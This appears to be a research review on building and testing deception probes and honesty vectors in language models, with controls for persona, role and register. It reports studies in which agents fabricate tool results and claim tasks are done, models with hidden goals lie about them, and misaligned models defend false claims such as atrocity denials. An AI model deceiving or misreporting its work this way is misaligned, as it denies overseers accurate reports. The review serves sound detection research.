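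*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reduced activations to their first three principal components in four models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes on those components reached AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.96 on data like their training data, compared with at least 0.999 for probes on the full activations. We would expect such losses from discarding most of the activation. With 20 components, the AUROC was at least 0.98 in every model. A few components can therefore miss much of what separates honest from deceptive answers in a particular dataset, whether that is deception or a quirk of the data.

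The same loss could explain the gains. A raw probe on this Llama model can use about 3,000 numbers, but the training sets had only 84 to 599 answers, so it can easily learn such quirks. A probe with three numbers is much less able to learn them, and it might transfer better for that reason alone, even if the three numbers had nothing to do with characters.

Mahadik and Skapars included two controls for this. One projects the activations onto a random subspace, and the other uses principal components of the training dataset. They plot the persona components against both, but in their written conclusions they claim an advantage only over raw activations. The random control may also be too weak. The main text describes probes on three persona components, while captions describe the random subspace as one-dimensional. If both descriptions are accurate, the persona probe had more information than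 the control, and its better performance would be weak evidence about personas.

### Whether the characters are needed

Mahadik and Skapars have a theoretical reason to expect characters to help. Following Joshi and colleagues and Marks and colleagues, they suppose that a model first infers what kind of speaker it is simulating and then writes what that speaker would say. Lies on different subjects may look different but come from similar speakers, so a probe that detects the kind of speaker would be closer to the cause of the lie than one that detects the features of a particular dataset. On this view, a role component in a deception vector can be useful, as long as it distinguishes deceptive speakers from honest ones and does not merely respond to acting.

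Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found a similar benefit without building any character vectors. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-play scenarios and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They used labelled answers from each test set to search the first 100 principal components of the training data for a small subset that would transfer. They also tried a method that required no test data, in which a language model read the highest- and lowest-scoring examples on each component and judged how well the component would generalise.

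| Components available to the probe | Reporting insider trading, AUROC | Sandbagging, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by the language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15, chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

Choosing the same number of components by explained variance did much worse than the guided search on both tests, so a small subspace isn't enough unless its components are well chosen. The dataset control in the persona study uses the leading components by variance, which can be a poor choice, so beating that control would not prove that characters are necessary.

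The comparison also involves some characters, because the training scenarios were role-play. But the language model chose components by the contrast they seemed to describe, which recovered 78% of the possible gain on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging. Persona prompts may be another way to make that choice, by training the probe on many deceptive speakers so that it picks up the differences that recur across them. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same model and data.

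*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness changes with the character the model is playing, and that these changes affect how well probes work. This supports using many characters, because a direction averaged over fifteen should be less tied to any one character than a direction from the default assistant alone. But most of these fifteen have jobs that involve handling information, so a probe built on them could still miss a very different kind of deceptive character.

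## Historical characters and what the model represents as true

Even if a model infers what kind of speaker it is simulating, as Mahadik and Skapars suppose, it may not take on that speaker's beliefs. When a model plays a flat-earther, its activations may still represent the claim that the Earth is flat as false, and a contrast built on that character would then contain a performance of the belief. If the model represents the claim as true while in character, its statement is not a lie, and the contrast may contain a change of belief.

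### What Darwin would have believed

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this with historical characters, because we know roughly what such people believed and which of their beliefs were wrong. The paper uses "belief" to mean only what its probes and behavioural tests measure. It studied ten real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five character types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

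For each character, a language model wrote 120 false claims that the character would probably have accepted, such as, for Darwin, that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light. The model also wrote 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. Sturgeon and colleagues call the first set "era-believed" and the second "era-false". Both sets are false, so comparing them shows the effect of the character's beliefs while the truth stays fixed.

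They produced the characters in four ways:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, era, way of talking and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers supplied biographical facts in the first person, without naming the character.
- Fine-tuning used 300 answers that another model had written in character.
- Open Character Training, a more thorough method, trained the model to prefer answers that fitted a written account of the character's worldview, and then trained it on its own self-descriptions in that role.

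Llama 3.3 70B gave the character's identity in all its answers under the system prompt and in 98.4% after fine-tuning. Giving the model biographical facts worked only about half the time, and often failed for obscure characters. If the system prompt did not change what the model represented as true, this was not because the model failed to adopt the character.

The truth probes were logistic regressions trained on 800 true and 800 false factual statements. The researchers placed each claim in the user's message and took the activation at its last token.

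### Less suppressed, but not true

Under a character, the probe's scores tended to fall for every kind of statement, including true ones. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore compared the size of the falls:

protection gap = (change for era-believed claims) − (change for era-false claims)

On Llama, the gap was +0.86 under the system prompt, +0.93 after fine-tuning, +0.46 with 32 biographical facts and +0.56 after character training. It was positive for every character under the first three methods and for 14 of the 15 after character training. Without a character, the probe scored the two kinds of claim about equally.

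The character therefore has some effect, but it does not make the false claims look true. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, false claims that were believed in the character's era scored 0.43 in Llama after fine-tuning, only 0.05 higher than before. Claims that are true today and that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86.

A score of 0.43 doesn't clearly indicate "false", though. Superseded theories sound like science, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly measure how coherent or likely a statement is. The small change in score is better evidence than the score itself, since it suggests that fine-tuning the model to talk like Darwin barely changed how it represents the aether.

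The truth probe does not seem to detect what the character would say. A separate probe distinguished era-believed from era-false claims with 95.2% accuracy, but its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction.

It is less clear how much of the gap comes from the particular character. At layer 30 of Llama, biographical facts about the right person gave a gap of +0.88, facts about other people gave +0.67, and encyclopaedia facts gave about +0.35. On Qwen 3 8B, only the right person's facts gave a positive gap. However, the Llama probe did no better than chance at telling true statements from false ones in chat format at layer 30. The gaps reported before this comparison come from layer 56, where the probe's AUROC was 0.92.

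### Standing by a false claim

The researchers also tested whether the models would defend their claims. They supplied a false claim as the model's own answer and had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another test, the user asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim. They ran the same tests on models with emergent misalignment, which behave maliciously in general after training on bad examples of a narrow kind.

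| Training | Defends the claim, Llama | Defends the claim, Qwen 3 8B | Reasons from the claim, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's answers | 14% | 17% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 62% | 42% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 43% | 82% |

In an example that Sturgeon and colleagues published with a summary of the paper, the fine-tuned Darwin withdraws his claim about the aether but stays in character, saying "I confess I am no physicist". This could be faithful role-play, because the prompt describes Darwin as modest and willing to admit uncertainty. But the fine-tuned characters defended 65% of the true claims they would have accepted, so modesty cannot be the whole explanation. They defended era-false claims only 0.5% of the time, which suggests they were only weakly committed to the character's own mistakes.

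The comparison with emergent misalignment is less direct, because those models were tested on different claims, in 13 categories from Holocaust denial to ordinary geography. They defended false claims at high rates in every category, even harmless claims such as Paris being the capital of Germany. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the test measures a general tendency to stick to what the model has already said. The misaligned Llama did this more for false claims, however, defending 56% of them and only 35% of true ones.

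In probes of the misaligned Llama, false claims about historical atrocities moved 0.28 of the way from the average false statement to the average true one, while ordinary factual claims barely moved. Denials of atrocities rose most in all three models tested, including Qwen 2.5 14B. The training data consisted of bad medical advice, so the models had not simply memorised false history. Some of the other claims are partly value judgements, such as one that calls Hitler a visionary leader, and a higher score for those could reflect approval. The denials are factual claims, so they are better evidence of a change in what the model represents as true, although a shift of 0.28 is only partial.

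Training also changed the truth direction. The probes for the original and misaligned Llama models had a cosine similarity of 0.58, so the researchers trained a new probe for each model. The rise for denials of atrocities was 0.29 with the new probe and 0.48 with the original one, so retraining the probe did not create the effect.

The amount of training does not explain the difference either. Llama trained on 7,049 answers from Ada Lovelace, the same number as in the medical data, defended her false beliefs 3% of the time, while a misaligned model trained on as many examples defended its false claims 46% of the time.

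### When character training goes deeper

Open Character Training falls between role-play and emergent misalignment. Measured with a probe retrained on each Llama model, the training raised era-believed claims relative to era-false ones by 0.201 on the scale from false to true. The difference was positive for all 15 characters. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a difference of −0.029. On Qwen 3 8B, character training gave a smaller difference of 0.089.

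On Llama, it also lowered the scores of truths that people in the character's era rejected, such as continental drift for Darwin. The model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. This looks more like adopting a worldview than reciting a few old theories.

The evidence that the falsehoods rose is stronger than the evidence that the modern truths fell. The difference for the falsehoods was only 0.04 on the original model's probe, but it rose to 0.39 when the researchers kept the probe's direction and recalibrated its scale. About 61% of the difference also remained when they removed the direction that separates era-believed from era-false claims. The original probe did not confirm a fall for the modern truths, although the model's denials are consistent with one.

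Sturgeon and colleagues report that the effect is clearest in the larger model. Size may be the reason, but Llama and Qwen also differ in their training data and design.

### A conversation that reverses the factuality direction

Other experiments have found representations that follow the role much more closely. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a classifier to distinguish factual answers from non-factual ones. They used yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and took the activation at the word "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's answer. They then measured how well the classifier separated the two answers to new questions:

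margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the classifier's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the other answer. A negative margin means the classifier scores the wrong answers as more factual.

Telling Gemma 3 27B that it was opposite day and showing it a couple of examples of reversed answers was enough to make the margin negative. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the direction represented which answer the model should give, much as the deception probes had responded to obedience. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data to make the classifier learn a more stable direction.

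The improved classifier also failed, but only on some questions. In one conversation, the model comes to claim that it is conscious. In another, it praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. By the end of each, the margin was negative for questions about the conversation's topic but had hardly changed for basic science. The model's own answers followed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 78% to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

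Lampinen and colleagues inserted both conversations as if Gemma had written them. A conversation that Gemma did write had a similar effect. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a conscious language model.

The researchers interpret these changes as role-play rather than changes in belief. This interpretation is supported by the fact that a belief would not normally reverse with each message. If they are right, the negative margin is evidence that the direction partly represents what the current speaker would assert. The chakra conversation is the better test of factual questions, because whether a language model has experiences is disputed.

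### What an evil character prefers

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal for preferences. They offered Gemma 3 27B pairs of tasks and used its choices to estimate how much it favoured each task. They then trained a probe to predict these estimates from the model's activations, using prompts that named no character.

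They then supplied responses to 500 harmful requests and to harmless versions of the same requests. With the default assistant, the probe scored the harmful responses 4.52 points below the harmless ones. When the prompt cast the model as Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake, the probe scored the harmful responses 1.15 points above the harmless ones. The order did not reverse with a similar probe on a separate text-embedding model, which represents only the content of the text, so the wording alone is unlikely to explain the change.

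The vector might represent obedience to the persona prompt instead of preference. There is some evidence against this, because steering with the vector could make Kross choose harmless tasks that his prompt told him to despise.

The clean reversal occurred only at the end of the assistant's response in Gemma. At the end of the user's message, and throughout the larger Qwen 3.5 122B, the difference between harmful and harmless tasks shrank under the evil character but did not change sign.

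The preference probe also scored true statements above false ones, and on Gemma this order reversed when the character was a compulsive liar. The prompt says that accuracy disgusts the liar, so the character could prefer false statements while knowing that they are false. The reversal therefore may not reflect a change in what the model represents as true. The probe on the text-embedding model also reversed when a prompt ordered the model to lie, so Gilg and colleagues have weaker evidence here than for harmful tasks.

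### Shallow roles and deeper personas

Beckmann and Butlin, who both also worked on the preference study, see these reversals as signs that a model may represent truth and value from its persona's point of view. Another possibility is that the model forms its own judgement and the persona filters how it expresses that judgement.

They explain the historical characters by distinguishing personas from roles. A persona is a stable set of dispositions that a model tends to return to, such as the helpful assistant or the evil character in emergent misalignment. Darwin is only a role, which the assistant can play without giving up its own view of the facts. Voldemort can be either. They cite work in which an assistant playing Voldemort refused harmful requests, but a model that had taken on the character more deeply did not.

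This distinction explains why ordinary role-play and emergent misalignment had such different effects on the truth probe. It fits the scripted argument about consciousness less well, because taking one side for a single message seems about as shallow as a role can be, yet it reversed the margin. Character training also gave Darwin and the others some of the depth that Beckmann and Butlin reserve for personas, so depth may be a matter of degree.

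### Why the results may differ

The probes measure different things, which explains some of the conflict. A poisoner and a doctor agree that arsenic kills, although they want different things. A preference vector can therefore follow an evil character while the truth direction hardly moves. The factuality classifier is harder to reconcile with the truth probe, because both are supposed to separate true from false. But the classifier was trained on answers in the assistant's turn, where the factual answer is usually also the appropriate one, while the truth probe was trained on plain statements with no speaker.

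Where the claim appears may also matter. In a conversation that drew Qwen 3 32B away from the assistant persona, Beckmann and Butlin found that the model's activations on the user's messages hardly depended on which persona was writing the replies. Since Sturgeon and colleagues placed their claims in the user's message, their probe could have missed some of what the character represents. However, they report similar results with the claims in the assistant's turn, and Darwin's retreat over the aether does not depend on a probe.

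Conversation length cannot be the main explanation, because three exchanges of opposite day reversed the factuality direction, while 32 exchanges of biographical facts did not make claims believed in the character's era look true. Whether the model has already taken a position on the claim may matter more. In the chakra conversation, it had repeatedly endorsed the ideas that the later questions tested. Darwin's system prompt does not mention the aether, so the aether may be more like the basic science questions, whose margin stayed positive.

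The challenge test only partly addresses this, because the model had asserted the claim just once before the user questioned it. Being questioned may also change the role the model is playing. When Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers about chakras, the margin moved partway back.

The studies also used different models. The clearest reversals come from Gemma 3 27B, which Sturgeon and colleagues did not test. Von Klinski and colleagues invented a character, Nora, who privately believed wrong answers in arithmetic. Their deception probe followed her beliefs on Gemma 3 27B but mostly followed real arithmetic on Llama 3.3 70B. Llama is also the main model in the study of historical characters. The choice of model could well explain the different results, although the opposite-day reversal also occurred in Qwen3 14B. It would help to separate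 these explanations if researchers had Darwin argue for the aether at length on both Llama and Gemma, then applied both kinds of probe to claims about the aether and about other subjects.

### What this means for persona prompts

If the results for historical characters carry over, the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person" probably leaves most of the model's factual knowledge unchanged. The resulting vector would reflect how the model performs dishonesty, and could fail to detect a model that has come to represent its false claims as true.

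A vector from a model with emergent misalignment may contain a change in what the model represents as true as well as a change of character. A probe built from prompted characters may also transfer poorly to trained ones. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 to be a sadist, the assistant's preference probe barely predicted its choices (correlation −0.10). But a probe from an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B did transfer weakly to a version trained to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice.

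A conversation can also reverse the effect of steering. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering Gemma along one direction made it more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras when no conversation came before them. After the chakra conversation, steering along the same direction made it more likely to answer "no".

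## Controls that separate concept, role and register

In most of the cases so far, the concept changed together with the character, the manner of speech or both. A control changes one of these while holding another fixed, for example by varying what a character does but keeping the same character. Each control rules out only some explanations, so a researcher usually needs several.

### A worked example with invented numbers

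Suppose that activations had only three dimensions. One measures lying (the concept), one measures how far the role is from the default assistant, and one measures villainous menace in the speech (the register). Real activations have thousands of dimensions without labels, and all the numbers here are invented. An honest answer from the default assistant lies at (0, 0, 0). Four other inputs lie at these points:

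- a plain lie from the default assistant: (2, 0, 0)
- a pirate who gives correct directions: (0, 3, 0)
- a villain who tells the truth: (0, 3, 4)
- a villain who lies: (2, 3, 4)

A researcher wants a vector for lying and uses the lying villain as one side of the contrast. The table compares three choices for the other side. Each score is the dot product of an input with the vector scaled to length 1.

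| Subtracted from the lying villain | Vector | Cosine with the concept | Plain lie | Pirate | Truthful villain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | (2, 3, 4) | 0.37 | 0.74 | 1.67 | 4.64 |
| Honest pirate | (2, 0, 4) | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0 | 3.58 |
| Truthful villain | (2, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the default assistant from the lying villain gives a poor lie detector, because the harmless pirate scores more than twice as high as the plain lie. Subtracting the pirate instead removes the role component, so the pirate correctly scores 0. However, the truthful villain still scores four times as high as the plain lie because the vector still contains the menace, an error that a test using only pirates would miss. Subtracting the truthful villain removes the menace as well, leaving only the lie.

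That result assumes that the interaction, the fourth term of the sum in the first section, is zero. Suppose the model represents this villain's lies differently from other lies, which adds 2 on a fourth axis. The contrast between the two villains is then (2, 0, 0, 2), whose cosine with the concept is only 0.71. Averaging the contrast over four characters, each with an interaction of that size on its own axis, would raise the cosine to 0.89. So it helps to use several characters, as long as each one both lies and tells the truth.

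### Seven controls

| Control | What stays fixed | What the result can reject | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same character lies and tells the truth | The character, and the register if the wording is similar | The role reading, if the scores differ | One of the answers may be out of character |
| A plain instruction to lie | The default assistant | Pure role and register readings, if the lie scores high | The lie is obedient, and the prompt mentions lying |
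| A harmless pirate or poet | Honest conduct | The pure concept reading, if the score is high | Poems and stories contain invented content |
| A truthful villain and a polite liar | Roughly, the distance from the assistant | The concept reading if the villain scores higher, the register reading if the liar does | Models play subtle liars badly |
| The user has the trait | The topic and the assistant's role | The claim that the vector tracks the model's own conduct, if it responds equally | The model may imitate or soothe the user |
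| Deception that nobody requested | The prompt, or at least the kind of task | The view that the vector only tracks a requested performance | Labels record behaviour, not intent |
| Removing the role direction | Nothing, since this edits the vector | The role reading, if detection survives | It deletes part of the concept where the two overlap |

### The same character on both sides

When von Klinski and colleagues placed a true and a false answer after the same character's prompt, the honesty vector of Zou and colleagues was one of the worst affected. On Gemma 3 27B, its AUROC was 0.982 when each answer followed its own prompt, but 0.201 when both followed the same prompt. Its success on that model therefore depended on the difference between the prompts. On Llama 3.3 70B, its AUROC fell much less, from 0.921 to 0.824.

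The same control can be built into the training data. Another of the probes tested was trained on DolusChat, a dataset by Cundy and Gleave that pairs a truthful and a dishonest answer to the same system prompt and question. With the character's prompt before both answers, this probe scored 0.901 on Llama, 0.934 on Gemma 3 and 0.955 on Gemma 4, and it did not do noticeably worse than with the original prompts on any model. This supports keeping the context fixed in training, although DolusChat was also the largest training set in the comparison, with 129,776 answers.

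DolusChat also shows how the control can fail. Its truthful answers repeat information from the system prompt and its dishonest ones contradict it, so truth and agreement with the prompt always occur together. On Llama, the probe scored only 0.032 on the bracket test, where the right answer breaks a formatting rule, apparently because it classified any conflict with the system prompt as a lie. But a probe trained on the same data scored 0.989 on Gemma 3, so the training set alone does not determine the outcome.

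Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used a fuller version of this design in much of a dataset of 163,016 transcripts. They took conversations in which the assistant had answered either honestly or deceptively, added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and supplied either a true or a false reply. This gives four combinations:

| Earlier answer | Reply "Yes" | Reply "No" |
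|---|---|---|
| Honest | True | False |
| Deceptive | False | True |

The label depends on the final reply. A probe that only recognised dishonest speakers would wrongly flag a liar who confesses and miss an honest speaker who falsely claims to have lied. A probe biased against the word "no", like the one in the Mistral honesty detector, would gain nothing from that bias. A one-word reply leaves little room for register to vary. However, these examples concern lies about the speaker's own earlier answer, which may differ from lies about the world.

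### A plain instruction with no character

A persona-free control varies the concept without naming a character, as in the prompt "Give an untruthful answer." Such prompts are more useful for testing a vector than for building one, because a vector built from them could represent the mention of lying in the prompt. If a lie told without a persona scores high on a vector built from honest and dishonest personas, that vector must represent more than role-play.

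Von Klinski and colleagues made a test that neither gives the model a persona nor tells it to lie. In a quiz, the user awards a point only for factually incorrect answers. After 16 rounds, nearly all with wrong answers, the researchers supply either the right or the wrong answer to a new question. Llama assigned a higher probability to the wrong answer than to the right one on every test item.

The probe trained on honest and deceptive people scored 0.399 on this test, and the one trained on role-play scenarios scored 0.720. Neither side of the test has a character, so role-play cannot explain the 0.399. The first probe may respond to how unexpected an answer is, or to the honest answer earning no point. Removing the character from a prompt therefore leaves other explanations for a score.

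The solution is again to combine the conditions, as von Klinski and colleagues did when they added correct but disobedient answers to a probe's training data. They also added a new subject, the symbols of chemical elements. The probe did equally well with only cities and Spanish words, so its improvement did not depend on the new subject.

### Harmless pirates, truthful villains and polite liars

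A pirate persona that gives correct directions can be used to test whether a vector responds to role-play even when nothing said is false. Poets and storytellers are less useful as controls because a detector may reasonably respond to made-up events. The baseline deception probe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) flagged many innocuous pieces of fiction, but it could have been responding to either the role-play or the made-up events.

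Harmless characters can also be used as negative examples in training. However, adding fiction to the Mistral honesty detector's training data fixed only its false alarms on stories. Negative examples work best when they closely resemble the positive ones, for example when the pirate and the assistant give the same directions in nearly the same words.

The pirate cannot reveal a register component if the register is menace, as the worked example showed. Detecting menace requires a truthful villain and a polite liar. Suppose a courteous con man is at (2, 3, 0) in the invented space. He would score 2.41 on the vector made by subtracting the default assistant, about half the truthful villain's 4.64. Only the vector made from the two villains ranks them correctly, with the con man at 2 and the truthful villain at 0.

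The villain needs a good reason to tell the truth. Otherwise, a high probe score could mean that the answer is surprising or out of character, which may be why a probe flagged a Boeing spokesperson's truthful answer. For example, a villain might correctly warn a rival that a bridge is guarded to make him take another road. This warning is true but manipulative, so it works as a negative example for lying but not for manipulation. A simpler negative example for lying is a villain who truthfully reports the boiling point of water.

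It is harder to get a model to play a polite liar. Yi and colleagues found that chat models often replace scheming with open aggression, so a model told to lie politely may lie badly or stop being polite. Researchers could write the liar's lines by hand and have the model read them, which would also control the wording. The experiment would then measure how the model represents a liar's text, which may differ from how it represents its own lies.

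### Whether a prompt can change only one thing

These designs assume that a researcher can change a character's honesty without changing much else. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption for ordinary preferences in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*. They told models that a user either likes or dislikes risk, then asked whether the user would choose a phone case in vivid tangerine or muted pewter. Attitude to risk had no bearing on colour under the researchers' rules.

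The researchers left the user's taste in colour out of the prompt, gave the user a definite preference, or specified that the user had no preference. They counted a case as spillover if changing a target trait, such as attitude to risk, shifted the probability of an unrelated choice by more than 15 percentage points. They tested five open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters on 477 simulated decisions.

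| What the prompt says about the unrelated preference | Decisions with spillover |
|---|---|
| A definite preference | 0% to 3.6% |
| No preference | 37.7% to 76.3% |

When the researchers asked what the prompt said about the user's taste, the models often correctly reported that it stated no preference, yet the attitude to risk still influenced their choice. A model's self-report is therefore a poor check on whether a prompt has changed only one thing.

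On one set of questions about unrelated preferences, the risk-seeking prompt moved answers away from the middle of a rating scale 99% of the time, compared with 12% for prompts that described a punctual or detail-oriented person. Describing a person was therefore not enough to cause the large shift. Honesty templates could use the same control by asking the model to pretend to be "a punctual person". A large response to this prompt would suggest that the vector responds to the pretence itself.

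The results also suggest how to control register. A prompt for a dishonest character "with no particular way of speaking" may still produce a villain's voice. Telling both the honest and the dishonest character to use short, plain sentences would probably work better, because definite preferences stopped most of the spillover. This extrapolates from choices about colours and sounds to activations for lying. Definite instructions can also weaken the trait under study. When given a stated preference for the muted option, Qwen3-32B kept only 82% of its intended response to the main trait. The researcher would therefore need to check that the dishonest character still lies.

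### Giving the trait to the user

A vector for hostility might reflect the model's own hostility, or hostility anywhere in the conversation. To tell these apart, Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, describe two vectors for each trait. The model-trait vector comes from instructions for the model to show the trait or its opposite. The user-trait vector comes from the model's responses to a user who shows the trait. They call the difference between them the "I-Thou" vector:

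v(I-Thou) = v(model) − v(user)

For their main trait, which they call "compliant", the researchers used eight instructions to answer completely and directly and eight to answer evasively. The models answered 15 questions under these instructions, and a judge kept about 200 answers from each set. The researchers took the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the answer began, so the wording of the answer could not directly affect the vector.

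Comparing the model-trait and user-trait vectors is a useful test, but subtracting one from the other can remove the concept itself. If the model represents lying in the same way whoever does it, the user-trait vector for lying would be (2, 0, 0) in the invented space. Subtracting it from the villain vector (2, 3, 4) leaves (0, 3, 4), which contains only role and menace. If the two vectors point in very different directions, the model may represent its own conduct separately, or it may just be preparing a different reply. For example, an assistant may try to calm a hostile user, and the user-trait vector would then include that response as well.

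Zhong and Li also compared the model-trait vector for compliance with the Assistant Axis. The cosine similarity was 0.10 on a Llama model and 0.13 on a Qwen model, compared with less than 0.05 for random directions, so only 1% to 2% of the vector's squared length lay along the axis. This suggests that an instruction-based trait vector need not contain much general role-play.

Part of the low overlap may come from token position, because the axis used activations from answer tokens while the trait vector used activations from the end of the prompt. The trait, unlike evil, is also close to the assistant's ordinary behaviour. The main direction shared by 88 traits had a cosine of about 0.52 with the axis, so a role component may reappear when researchers average over many characters.

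### Deception that nobody asked for

Smith and colleagues object that a role-playing model may only be acting. Studying models that deceive without being told to partly avoids this objection. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen3-14B agent tasks it could not complete properly, for example because a tool was broken or a file did not exist. The agent reported the problem in some runs, but in others it invented a result or used a different source, then presented the task as finished.

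The researchers found the first step in each run that revealed which way it would go, and used only the activations before it. They then calculated an honesty direction from 1,500 runs, half of them honest:

v = (1/T) × Σ [h(honest runs of task type t) − h(deceptive runs of task type t)]

Here h is the average activation, and the sum runs over the T = 5 types of task. Averaging first within each type prevents the direction from just separating broken tools from missing files. The agent has the same general role on both sides of the contrast and has not yet written the deceptive result, so neither a villain's character nor the wording of the lie can explain the difference.

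When a detector predicted that a run would become deceptive, Li and colleagues steered the agent along this direction. Deceptive outcomes fell from 50% to 27% of all runs. Of the 216 steered runs that would otherwise have been deceptive, 121 became honest, but 13 of the 48 that would have been honest became deceptive. The direction therefore influences honesty, but steering along it sometimes has the opposite of the intended effect.

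The detector reached an AUROC of 0.894 just before the revealing step. It uses a learned, nonlinear comparison between a new run and earlier ones, so this score does not measure how well the direction v would work as a probe. The score also does not show what the detector responds to. An agent that keeps retrying a broken tool may be more likely to invent a result later, so the detector could be responding to the repeated failures before the agent has formed any plan to deceive. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their labels describe behaviour, not intent. Pairing honest and deceptive runs that have the same number of failed attempts would be a stricter test.

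The choice of model that supplies the activations also matters. *AgentDecept* (2026) had GLM-4.7-Flash read transcripts from a Gemini agent under pressure, and trained linear probes on GLM's activations. Because GLM did not write the transcripts, the probes can only use what a reader could infer from them. A probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive transcripts at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, the kind of low false-alarm rate a monitor would need.

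Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the clues in the text by comparing two models trained to have different hidden goals. In transcripts with the same structure, both models deny having a particular goal, but only one is lying. A probe separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995, which is strong evidence that it detects something beyond role or register in the text. But the probe is a small transformer that reads several layers, so the result does not show that a single direction could separate them.

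### Removing the role direction

A researcher who already has a mixed vector can try to remove the role component by projection:

v′ = v − (v · r) × r

Here r is the role direction, scaled to length 1. In the invented space, projecting (0, 1, 0) out of the villain vector (2, 3, 4) leaves (2, 0, 4), the same result as subtracting the pirate vector. So even a perfect projection does not remove the menace.

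In practice, the researcher has to estimate r from characters, who may also be less honest than the assistant. Suppose the average character lies at (1, 3, 0). Projecting out this direction has the following effect:

(2, 3, 4) − 1.1 × (1, 3, 0) = (0.9, −0.3, 4)

The factor is 1.1 because the dot product of the two vectors is 11 and the squared length of (1, 3, 0) is 10. The projection removes nearly all of the role component, but it also removes more than half of the concept component, and the cosine with the concept falls from 0.37 to 0.22. The pirate's score is now −0.22, close enough to zero that a test with pirates would make the projection look successful. The same projection would also damage the correct vector (2, 0, 0), changing it to (1.8, −0.6, 0).

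The problem arises whenever concept and role are correlated in the characters used to estimate r, as they probably are with the Assistant Axis. A lie detector that gets worse after projection did not necessarily rely on role-play.

Ren and colleagues encountered a similar problem with spillover, where persona prompts shift unrelated ratings. They first projected out a four-dimensional subspace that captured these shifts, which stopped the spillover but also destroyed most of the response to the intended trait. They then excluded the part of the subspace that overlapped with the intended response and projected out only the rest. Across eight models, this reduced the unwanted shift by 56% to 86% and kept 86% to 99% of the intended response. Projecting out random subspaces changed neither the shift nor the response.

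For the invented vector, the equivalent step is to remove the concept from (1, 3, 0) before projecting, which leaves (0, 3, 0) and does no damage. But this requires a good estimate of the concept direction, which is what the researcher was trying to find. A contrast with the same character on both sides could supply one. Removing the concept first also means that anything concept and role share stays in the concept vector.

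The improved method worked much less well for choices between two options, where it removed only 13% to 31% of the spillover. Ren and colleagues explain that when a model answers, it compares each pair of options with the description of the person, so the spillover does not follow one fixed direction. When they blocked attention from the question and options to that description, spillover fell but the intended response also weakened. No level of blocking achieved both low spillover and a strong intended response in all five models. If role and deception are intertwined in the same way, no projection will separate them cleanly.

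### If the default assistant is itself a character

If the default assistant is itself a character, as Marks and colleagues propose, then no control may be free of personas. The Assistant Axis gives this some support, because Lu and colleagues could place the assistant in the same space as their other characters.

The objection is correct, but a control only needs to keep the persona the same on both sides, not remove it. In the invented example, suppose the default assistant has its own role and manner of speech and lies at (0, 1, 1) instead of (0, 0, 0). If every other input moves by the same amount, the differences between inputs stay the same. "Persona-free" then means that the prompt introduces no difference in persona.

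A more serious version of the objection is that honesty may be part of the assistant's identity. An assistant that lies without being asked may already be a different character, in which case C and R change together even if the prompt stays constant. Mahadik and Skapars found the default assistant close to their honest characters, which fits this account.

Researchers can test how much of the vector depends on the assistant by calculating the difference between lying and telling the truth for the assistant, an honest pirate, a truthful ghost and several other characters. If these differences point in similar directions, the vector cannot just encode leaving the assistant persona, because the model has already left it when playing the pirate or the ghost. If they point in different directions, the model may have no single representation of lying that is independent of the speaker. Repeating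 the test in a base model, which has no trained assistant, would show whether the similarity depends on post-training.

The researcher must also decide whose beliefs to use when labelling a statement as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues use the beliefs that the default assistant states consistently when it has no incentive to lie, so the labels reflect the assistant's point of view. A study of whether characters intend to deceive would need to use each character's beliefs.
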